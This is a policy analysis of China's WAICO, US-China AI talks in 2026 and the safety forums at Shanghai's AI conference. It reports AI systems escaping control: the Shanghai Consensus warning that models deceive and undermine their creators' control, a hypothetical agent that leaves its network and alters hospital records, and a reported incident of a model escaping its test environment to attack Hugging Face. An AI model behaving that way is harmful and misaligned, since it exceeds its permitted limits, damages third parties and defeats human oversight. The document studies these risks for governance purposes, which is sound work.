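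Existing ties to China predict WAICO membership better than anything that happened at the conference. All nine countries whose leaders signed the Tianjin declaration on AI later signed the WAICO agreement: Belarus, China, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, but its leader is not listed in the Tianjin text, and it has not appeared in any announcement of WAICO's members. If the conference had been persuading undecided governments, the list would probably include more unexpected members. Brazil comes closest, but it chaired BRICS when the group adopted its AI statement.

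### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan joined an American AI initiative and China's WAICO within three weeks. The State Department launched the American initiative, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is not legally binding. Ten partners joined at its second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Kazakhstan was one of the ten, and it signed the WAICO agreement on 16 July.

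The two initiatives are relevant to Kazakhstan for different reasons. The United States and its partners need minerals, and Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and has deposits of many other metals. China offers training, open models and a role in a new organisation. Kazakhstan also has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of government leaders and technology executives that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July. The country borders both Russia and China, and its governments have long described their foreign policy as "multi-vector", meaning that they maintain ties with several powers to avoid depending on one.

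Neither signature required Kazakhstan to give anything up. The money on offer was also modest. In its first call for proposals after the June summit, the State Department anticipated three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a customs pilot in Panama. Kazakhstan's decision to sign both is therefore weak evidence of whose rules it would follow if it had to choose. It would have to choose if, for example, Washington made the sale of advanced chips to a Kazakh data centre conditional on keeping Chinese companies out, or if WAICO adopted a standard for AI agents that American products didn't meet. Until then, Kazakhstan gives up little by joining both camps, and doing so may even improve the terms that each side offers.

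At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on the economic opportunities of AI. According to bne IntelliNews, a person familiar with the Trump administration's position told Reuters that Kazakhstan was the only country to have signed both that statement and the WAICO agreement. The outlet interprets this as a sign that America's partners are reluctant to back the Chinese body.

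The overlap is small. If the 28 foreign countries that signed in Shanghai in July had been chosen at random from UN members, about five would also have signed the American statement. But governments can only sign what they are offered, and Washington and Beijing may each have focused on countries they expected to agree. The claim also comes from one side, and it predates the nine later WAICO signatures.

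The membership of Pax Silica, the American-led group, makes it difficult to describe WAICO as the voice of the Global South. Five of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June are in Latin America: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that India and the Philippines had signed earlier. Developing countries evidently disagree about whether China or the United States has more to offer them, or about which is riskier to offend.

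### The governments outside

Most governments that stayed out of WAICO seem to have avoided explaining why. Their reasons have to be inferred from where they chose to work on AI instead, and those choices differ a good deal.

The United States objects to global AI rules whoever proposes them, including the UN, so it was never likely to accept binding rules from an organisation in Shanghai. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, represented Washington and spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Trump was blunter in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

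The European Union has the opposite problem with WAICO, since it already regulates AI and wants others to take risk more seriously. Its representative in Geneva, Roberto Viola, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU joined Pax Silica in June, as did Germany, Greece and the Netherlands individually. European governments thus cooperate with Washington on supply chains through Pax Silica and work on risk elsewhere, and have not used WAICO for either.

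Britain has also signed Pax Silica. The British government invited China to the Bletchley summit in 2023 despite some domestic criticism, so it does not object to discussing AI risk with Beijing. But Britain hosted that summit, and its subject was narrow. If Britain joined WAICO, it would be joining an organisation whose purposes and headquarters China had already decided.

India is the most important country missing from both the Tianjin declaration and WAICO, because it is the largest developing country and has its own claim to lead the others. In February 2026 it hosted the AI summit at which 88 countries adopted a declaration, more than twice as many as have signed the WAICO agreement. India also has a disputed border with China, and has restricted Chinese apps and investment since their soldiers fought there in 2020. It still cooperates with China on AI where it has an equal say in the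 text, as in BRICS, but its absence from the Tianjin declaration and WAICO suggests that it is less willing to do so where China sets the agenda.

No announcement about WAICO mentions Singapore, though it might seem a natural member. It has close commercial ties with both China and the United States and a place on the AI for Good Global Commission, and it was among the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Singapore has been cautious while Kazakhstan has been enthusiastic, even though both governments try to stay on good terms with everyone. Singapore depends much more on American technology companies and already has access to advanced chips, so it has more to lose and less to gain from joining.

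### Has Washington changed course?

Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators credited the conference with bringing the United States into talks on AI. They argued that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after 28 countries had joined China's new organisation in Shanghai.

The dates do not support this. Ng and Chan and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) both report that Trump and Xi agreed to hold an AI dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, two months before the signing. On 21 July, the day after the conference closed, Reuters revealed the plan for September talks, which may be why the talks looked like a reaction to the conference. The commentators could still make the weaker claim that Washington had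 been worried about WAICO since Li proposed it in 2025. But the two governments had many other reasons to talk, including the growing power of their models and American complaints that Chinese companies were copying US models.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. WAICO can't have begun as one, because Li proposed it five months before the State Department launched Pax Silica, though the American initiative may have given Beijing a reason to hurry.

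The policy behind Pax Silica predates Li's speech, although Pax Silica itself came late enough to be a response to WAICO. Three days before the speech, the White House published the Trump administration's AI plan, which called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Competition for signatures may have affected the timing of the American statement in June 2026, when China's plans for Shanghai were public.

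On chips, Washington moved further away from what Xi had asked for. In his July speech, Xi criticised countries for stretching the idea of national security. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) considered the curbs a threat to the fragile improvement in relations.

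### What the autumn talks produced

Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026. He urged Trump to support safeguards to keep AI under human control, but Trump resisted limits on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still announced several results two days later.

The most practical step China and the US agreed on was a channel for handling incidents that involve AI, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The channel could matter if, for example, an AI agent developed in one country attacked computers in the other and each government needed to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Its value would depend on details such as who answers, how fast, and which incidents a government has to report.

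The United States and China also set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The name reflects Trump's preferred term for the technology, which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Officials from the two countries had held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, so the September agreement mostly revived a practice that had lapsed.

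In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement the next day and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. He spoke of "major military operations", which is broader than Xi and Biden's November 2024 commitment that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the other could verify its compliance. Reuters' report of his remarks, carried by AsiaOne, does not mention a session of the new dialogue. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

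The conference had little visible part in any of this. The military agreement covers a subject that all the conference's governance documents leave out. Xi repeated his phrase about human control in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen, but the phrase dates from the 2023 Initiative, which he announced in Beijing.

The case that the conference influenced the incident channel is slightly stronger. Graylin and colleagues describe a session at the 2026 conference where speakers proposed that rivals share definitions of an AI incident, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. The speakers modeled this on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules for avoiding collisions while remaining adversaries. The channel came two months later and resembles the proposal, so the session could have influenced it. But crisis hotlines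 are an old idea that American and Chinese officials know well, and there is no evidence that the negotiators got this one from the conference.

### Geneva and the UN Secretary-General

On 6 July 2026, ten days before WAICO's signing ceremony, the UN opened a much larger meeting in Geneva, the two-day first session of its Global Dialogue. The UN invited all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of participant to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

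This helps explain why WAICO appeals to governments, since China promises capacity building. It also raises concern about who will set WAICO's priorities. In Geneva, a civil society group or a university could at least make its case in the same hall as the ministers. WAICO's members are states, so if it follows their ranking, safety will tend to come second unless the organisation gives outsiders a way to be heard.

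Most UN members are developing countries, and many had supported the 2024 resolution on capacity building, so the ranking is not evidence that China had changed anyone's mind. The need for capacity building is also real. According to the scientific panel's first report, presented in Geneva, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 percent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 percent or so.

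António Guterres wants the UN to address this itself and has proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. By July, more than 20 member states had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network, according to Graylin and colleagues. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to secure the General Assembly support and government money that the fund needs.

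Guterres then travelled to Shanghai, where he attended the WAICO signing and spoke at the conference's opening ceremony. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions his presence just before explaining that the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. His attendance was a diplomatic success for China, since it made a body outside the UN look like a UN partner. The decision to attend was probably fairly easy for Guterres, because China is the second-largest contributor to the UN budget and supports his two AI bodies, while the current American government is hostile to both ideas. However, his attendance gave WAICO no legal connection to the UN, and no such connection has been announced since.

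### A rival, a complement or a caucus

Observers have interpreted WAICO's relation to the UN in three ways. Some consider it a rival. *Caixin*, as summarised in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), describes it as part of a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Guey and colleagues classify it as "competitive regime creation", the political science term for dissatisfied states building new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones. China's change of position since 2023, when it wanted to discuss an institution within the UN, also fits this reading.

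It isn't obvious what WAICO would compete against, because the UN's two AI bodies have no binding rules. China also has much wider support at the UN than in WAICO, so it would lose an advantage by weakening the UN's role in AI governance. WAICO would become a real rival to existing international bodies if it adopted technical standards that conflicted with theirs and its members used those standards in regulation or public purchasing.

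WAICO could also become the main forum by default. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, whereas a treaty organisation like WAICO has no such end date. If governments at the UN did not agree to renew the Dialogue, countries that wanted a permanent place to discuss AI would have few alternatives to WAICO that were open to all of them.

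A second group of observers expects WAICO to complement the UN. WAICO's planned work on training, data and computing power is nearly the same as what Guterres wants his fund to do, and developing countries need more of it than either is likely to provide. Similar aims don't guarantee cooperation, and the two organisations could easily train the same officials while both overlook clinics that need computers. A joint programme, a Chinese contribution to the UN fund, or WAICO centres that also belonged to the UN's training network would be better evidence of cooperation. None of these had been announced by early December 2026.

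Finally, WAICO might work as a caucus, where developing countries settle on common positions before larger negotiations. Guey and colleagues expect this, and it is plausible because many of the members already coordinate in other groups. But a caucus without India, Argentina or the Philippines would speak for only part of the developing world. China would also take part in the caucus, which could be awkward when other members wanted something from it, such as cheaper access to its models. And the Group of 77 and the group of UN members led by China and Zambia already do similar work. Whether WAICO's members submit joint proposals or speak separately at the May 2027 session will be a good test.

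For now, the complementary reading best describes the work China has announced, and the caucus reading describes how members could most easily use WAICO before it has staff or money. The rival reading depends more on what China might do with the organisation later. That possibility is worth taking seriously, but there isn't yet enough published evidence to confirm it.

### Whether to engage

Alvin Wang Graylin thinks the rival reading is right about China's intentions and the complementary reading is right about the substance. Graylin therefore concludes that Western governments should engage with WAICO rather than boycott it, because otherwise China alone will control the training and infrastructure programmes that developing countries have asked for. Graylin suggests three inexpensive forms of engagement: becoming observers, sending experts to work on standards for evaluating models, and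 making WAICO's programmes compatible with the proposed UN fund.

Graylin and colleagues also set out the sceptics' argument that Beijing gives up little by cooperating on these terms, while Western participation would make Chinese standards look multilateral. Participation might also lend respectability to China's rules on political content, which Chinese regulators treat as part of AI safety. Graylin accepts that the sceptics understand China's motives but thinks they ask the wrong question, because an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the present situation and gives outsiders a new way to check what the other side is doing, even if it also benefits China.

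The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank offers some support for this. Britain applied to join in 2015 despite American objections, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank adopted lending and environmental rules fairly close to those of the World Bank, and its European members helped draft them. But those governments joined before the bank opened, and a bank has to satisfy investors and credit-rating agencies. China and its partners finished WAICO's treaty before any major Western democracy took part, and the organisation doesn't need to borrow money.

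Observer status is therefore a weaker position than the one Britain had in 2015, though a government would give up little by trying it. An observer could at least see the draft standards and the budget, and could leave if it found that China decided both and the members merely approved them. The published summaries of the agreement do not mention observers, so a government that wanted to follow Graylin's advice would first have to ask Beijing whether the treaty allows them.

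## What happens in the conference's safety forums

If governments followed Graylin's advice and sent experts to work on evaluation standards, those experts would meet many of their Chinese counterparts at the conference's safety forums. Scientists, think tanks and some officials use these side events to discuss AI risks in more detail than China's official proposals do. In *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about that year's conference, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 in 2024, among more than 100 smaller forums. Work presented at the safety forums includes a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. In 2026, one session produced a proposal for rival countries to report AI incidents to each other. It is less clear that the companies building Chinese models share the speakers' worries.

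### Who runs the forums

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, held its own forum at the conference in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance has held one four years in a row, according to the institute's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory supplies much of the technical work.

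The China AI Safety and Development Association joined them in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that a coalition of universities, laboratories and think tanks announced the association at the Paris AI summit that February and described it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao and State Council adviser Xue Lan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That July, the association ran the conference's first plenary session on safety. Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission told the audience that the association's founders had acted with government support, which no official had publicly confirmed before.

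These organisations overlap a good deal. Xue is also dean of the Tsinghua institute, and Concordia AI writes documents with the Shanghai laboratory. Ideas can therefore pass easily between forums, but agreement among the organisers isn't the same as several independent opinions.

Much of the programme is public. Concordia AI put the speeches from its 2024 forum on YouTube, and the association released a full recording of its three-hour plenary. In 2026 the Tsinghua forum had more than 300 people in the room and over 150,000 views online. Other meetings are closed, including a July 2025 workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, held by Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua. It used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Closed meetings let officials and company staff speak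 more freely, but outsiders learn little more than the topic and who hosted.

The word "governance" in a forum's title is a poor guide to its content. At Fudan University's 2026 forum, the releases included software to help review the ethics of medical research, an index of AI governance in 40 economies and a collection of case studies from small businesses in Shanghai, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026). Alibaba Cloud co-organised the forum, and an Alibaba manager presented the security features of one of the company's products. Counting safety and governance forums therefore overstates how much time speakers spent discussing dangerous behaviour by advanced models.

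### Proposals from 2024

Some speakers discussed loss of control two years before Xi mentioned it at the conference. At Concordia AI's forum on 5 July 2024, Yoshua Bengio presented the interim findings of an international scientific report on advanced AI. A panel of researchers from Berkeley, the Shanghai laboratory and two Chinese universities agreed that existing methods could not ensure that models were safe. One panellist, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, worried about systems that copy or improve themselves, according to Concordia AI (2024).

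Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, wanted developers to devote 10 percent of their AI research to safety. Ji Weidong, a law professor in Shanghai, supported devoting a third. The Action Plan a year later included neither figure and asked only for more research.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment was more cautious about what governments could achieve. He recommended "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement", meaning that experts in China and the United States would compare good practice and improve safety at home without waiting for their leaders to sign anything. This cooperation would be modest, but it would survive a bad year in relations between the two governments.

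Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, closed the forum with his "45-degree law", a recommendation that developers improve a model's safety at about the same rate as its capability. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. There is no common unit for measuring the two, so a developer could claim to be on the diagonal by choosing easy safety tests. The idea became more useful when Zhou's colleagues tried to turn it into specific limits.

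### Hinton and the Shanghai Consensus

Geoffrey Hinton drew the safety programme's largest audience in July 2025, on what seems to have been his first visit to China. Dawn reported that he compared developing AI to keeping a cute tiger cub as a pet. The owner has to be confident of the cub's behaviour before it is strong enough to kill. Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official accounts of the meetings record general agreement that AI needs both development and safety, but they don't mention which dangers Hinton raised. There is no public sign that either official changed a policy afterwards.

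Just before the conference, from 22 to 25 July, Hinton had joined Chinese and foreign scientists at the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement, the Shanghai Consensus, warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu, along with research scientists from the Shanghai laboratory and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun.

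The signatories wanted developers of frontier AI to provide assurance that their systems are safe, which places the burden of proof on the company. They also called for commitments to global red lines for the behaviour of AI systems, a demand that only governments could fully meet. Such a line might, for example, forbid a system to copy itself onto other computers without permission. The lines had to be verifiable, so that one country could check whether another was observing them. Finally, the signatories wanted more money for research on systems that are safe by design, rather than systems that developers try to make safe after training.

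Earlier statements in the series had mostly treated these dangers as future risks. In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

The conference deserves little credit for the statement. The dialogues began in Oxford in 2023, and participants had already recommended red lines at a meeting in Beijing in 2024, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The participants would probably have met in 2025 anyway, though the conference made Shanghai a convenient place and helped put Hinton in front of officials the same week.

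The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* made a similar demand later that year. Over 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state signed it, urging the UN to set binding limits, as Xiaomeng Lu notes in DigiChina. The idea was common among safety researchers by then, and there is no evidence that the call's organisers took it from Shanghai.

### How the risk framework sets its thresholds

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has lasted longer. Its central idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper that appeared five months after Zhou's speech. The paper describes "red lines" for extreme risks and "yellow lines" that give warning before a model reaches a red line. The yellow lines are meant to complement policies such as Anthropic's, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. The framework is thus partly a Chinese adaptation of an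 American company's practice, much as Sheehan had recommended.

The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI released the first version at the 2025 conference. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception by models, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, and AI that carries out AI research outside human control. For each risk, a red line marks an unacceptable outcome and a yellow line marks an early sign of danger.

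Assessors consider a model's deployment environment, the possible threat sources and the capabilities that would enable the harm, then place the model in one of three zones. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is much riskier if anyone can use it online than if only vetted staff can use it inside a closed network, where few people could abuse it and the developer would notice quickly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains what each zone means and adapts the response for open-weight models, whose developers can't withdraw downloaded copies.

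| Zone | General response | Response for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard safety measures | Publish the weights and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Deploy only with stronger safeguards and authorisation | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted users |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend or postpone the release |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the first version, reports tests of 18 models, all of which were in the green or yellow zone. None crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The hacking results became dated quickly, because leading models have become far better at hacking since July 2025.

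Work on the framework continued, as promised. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February 2026 and paid more attention to AI agents. Shanghai AI Lab also released software for running the safety tests and diagnosing their results, according to its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. By November the framework had reached version 2.0, and Tse and colleagues had written their companion to it. Five publications in 16 months is a good record, since many conference documents are hard to trace after their launch ceremony.

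### Applying the framework to open models

The November companion is also the clearest case of a discussion at the conference reaching a developer. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Tse and colleagues thank participants in a workshop on open-weight governance that Concordia AI and the safety organisation FAR.AI held at the 2026 conference. They also thank participants in a similar workshop in Paris, so the conference helped but may not have been essential.

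The paper sets a lower bar for calling an open-weight model dangerous. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for abuse and close accounts. After it publishes the weights, a skilled team can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model to people who could never have removed them themselves. The paper therefore calls for developers to test both the version they plan to release and the most dangerous version somebody else could make from it. It cites research in which training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making it forget hazardous knowledge.

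Openness also helps defenders, who can study the same model and build protection with it. The companion accounts for this by adding a fourth consideration, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when the combined danger from its environment, threat sources and capabilities exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment and give no numerical scale for adding the parts together. Two honest assessors could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a company eager to publish would prefer the more favourable answer.

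It is also hard to decide whose resilience counts. The companion refers to "the receiving society", but a model published online reaches every society at once. A country with good hospitals, secure networks and a capable public health service might withstand a release that would do serious damage elsewhere. If the threshold depends on the weakest country, developers could publish very few frontier models. If it depends on China or the United States, poorer countries bear a risk they had no part in accepting, which fits badly with the conference's promises to the Global South.

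The companion's list of risks also leaves out loss of control, although the main framework has red lines for it. Tse and colleagues say they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes this danger worse, and they plan to add it if such evidence appears. The omission is defensible in a document about what openness changes, but it means the part of the work with a frontier developer's name on it deals mostly with misuse and accidents.

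### Zhou Bowen's testing plan

In 2026 Zhou turned from thresholds to testing. Paul Triolo, writing in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, describes Zhou's plan to combine tests of capability, safety, agent behaviour and tool use in a single process that would continue throughout a model's life. Developers often test a model thoroughly only when it is nearly finished. Under the plan, engineers would also test earlier versions, so they could see when a dangerous skill first appeared and might correct it before training went further. Testing would continue after release, because a model that is safe in conversation may behave differently once it can run programs or spend money.

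This requires saved versions of the model from different stages of training and records of its internal activity, which most outside testers don't have. The Shanghai laboratory has both for the models it trains itself, and its OpenCompass system already runs hundreds of tests on its own and other developers' models. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. It can download their open-weight models afterwards, but that is too late for the most important part of the plan. Triolo does not report any company agreeing to open its training process to the laboratory.

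On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI presented version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which is already in use and publishes independent evaluations of leading models. An August update reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The day before the launch, Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua released version 1.0 of an Agent Safety Governance Framework, which includes methods for classifying threats from AI agents. By early December, there was no public record of a company or regulator using the framework.

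### Reporting incidents without a shared law

The most practical idea for cooperation in 2026 came from a session on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work. According to Graylin, whose account is the main public record of the session, speakers argued that AI rivals could keep their own laws and agree only on how to connect them. Their model was private international law, the rules courts use when a dispute crosses borders. These rules determine which country's law applies and whether one country's courts will respect a judgment from another, so a French and a Brazilian company can do business even though their countries' contract laws differ.

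The proposals included shared tests whose results each side would recognise, along with a common list of incident types, a reporting format and urgency thresholds modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

A hypothetical case shows how these parts would work together. A company in Shenzhen uses an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its own network. The agent finds a password, uses it to leave the network and begins altering records at a hospital group in Ohio. The company notices and has to report the incident.

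The company first chooses a category from the common list, which might distinguish a person using AI to attack someone, an AI system exceeding its permitted limits, and the theft of a model. It picks the second, so American officials know that China considers this an accident. The standard report then gives the name and version of the model, who was operating it, what instructions it had, which computers it reached and whether it is still running.

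The thresholds determine how quickly the report is sent. If the agent had only read a public web page, the two governments might put the incident in a quarterly summary. Because the agent is still changing hospital records, the Chinese authorities have to alert their American counterparts within an hour. (The speakers' proposal, as Graylin describes it, includes no such deadlines.) After the emergency, a Chinese laboratory runs a shared test to see whether the model will leave a simulated network when it finds a password. American officials accept the result because they know the test, so the company doesn't have to give them the model. China may punish the company under Chinese law, and the hospital group can sue in an American court.

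The arrangement would work only if the company told the truth. When two ships nearly collide, there are witnesses on both, but an AI company may be the only party that knows what its agent did, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The governments that signed the 1972 agreement commanded the ships, but private companies operate most advanced AI systems, so each government would first have to make its own companies report. Even an honest report couldn't prove that an attack was accidental, but false reports would be easier to expose if they had to include specific times and systems.

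A real incident around the time of the conference had some of the same features. According to Triolo, an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Kristy Loke writes in the same collection that the defenders used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after an American model refused to help. Incidents that involve models from more than one country are hard to keep within one country's reporting system.

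Participants at the closed workshop in Shanghai raised the idea of crisis coordination in July 2025, over a year before China and the United States agreed on their incident channel. This makes it somewhat more plausible that discussions around the conference helped make the agreement possible. But the workshop's rules keep confidential who argued for what, and no public document connects the workshop to the negotiators.

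### A standard like the nuclear agency's

Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for evaluating AI safety on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), possibly linked to the UN. Graylin considered this the conference's most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation.

The comparison could mean two things. The IAEA publishes safety standards, which most countries apply through their own regulators, and it sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A common standard for AI tests resembles the safety standards, and would be much easier to accept than inspections because no foreign inspector would have to enter a laboratory. But it would provide less reassurance, because a company could run the agreed tests on one model and keep a more dangerous one on another computer,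 whereas nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and seal a container.

Graylin's finding is encouraging mainly because the subject came up unprompted. But people at a conference risk little by supporting a general idea in conversation, and Graylin doesn't name those who did or say how many there were. Many of the Chinese participants also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. By early December 2026 no government had followed up with a formal proposal.

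### A growing network and its limits

Triolo saw a network of specialised Chinese AI safety organisations in 2026, and he thinks foreign observers have been wrong to look for a single institute. He considers the network mature enough to become an important partner for other countries. In his account, Shanghai builds the technical means of testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter and how governments should respond. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) also describes a shift in topics from bias and deepfakes towards weapons and loss of control.

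There is evidence for this outside the conference. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for frontier risks that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance produced with several partners. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, China's main standards body for AI set up a working group on safety, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark. These organisations work all year and would exist without the four-day conference, which mostly gives them a place to meet one another and be seen by foreigners.

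Graylin spent more time on what developers want and came away less impressed. Laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which many of them already found burdensome. Regulators were concerned mainly with information security and political content. Some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control, but it was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, and even misuse for biological or chemical weapons received little notice. Some developers blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that a company short of computing power will cut back on testing. This is probably partly true, since thorough testing is expensive, but developers who want more chips also have an interest in making the argument.

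The two accounts are compatible because they mostly describe different groups. Triolo was judging the evaluators and policy institutes, and he is partly a participant in that world, having spoken on a panel at the Tsinghua forum. Graylin was describing the companies that a network of such evaluators is supposed to check. Triolo concedes that the Shanghai laboratory is at once a developer, a state-supported institute, a commercial operation and a possible judge of its competitors. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned after the previous conference that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from those of other countries. That warning applies better to the regulators Graylin describes than to the scientists who signed the Shanghai Consensus.

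Graylin's account is more useful for predicting what will happen to a dangerous model, because the company that owns the model decides whether to release it unless a regulator intervenes. Concordia AI's own evaluations also support that account. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its monitoring platform that leading models' safeguards against misuse were improving while their safety against loss of control had stagnated. A think tank close to the state had also ranked loss of control as a fairly low priority.

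Graylin thinks the Chinese authorities may be more open to proposals about misuse than to proposals about loss of control. At least one developer, Z.AI, took misuse into account when it released GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, the company gave the model to vetted security partners first and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. It cited "dual-use" risk, the possibility that people would use the model's abilities to do harm.

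## Whether AI developers and Chinese regulators have changed their conduct

Z.AI changed its conduct, the strongest of the three grades of effect, when it decided to give GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before publishing the model's weights. Other Chinese developers have also changed how they test, describe or release their models since 2024, and Chinese regulators have tightened several rules. Most of these changes have more likely causes than the conference. The clearest exception came in October 2026, when China's commerce ministry promised to ease technology exports for joint work among WAICO members.

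### The safety commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from the AI Industry Alliance of China. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support safety research, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, 2024).

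*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) identifies the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, as a closer model for the pledge than the Shanghai Declaration. The two texts are similar throughout and sometimes use identical language. The Seoul organisers had also approached Chinese companies before the summit, although only Zhipu signed there. The conference could also have inspired the pledge, which came five months after the Shanghai Declaration, but Chinese companies had good reasons to sign in December 2024 whether or not they had attended the conference. The Chinese alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, and a pledge it drew up in 2019 and 2020 later supplied the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

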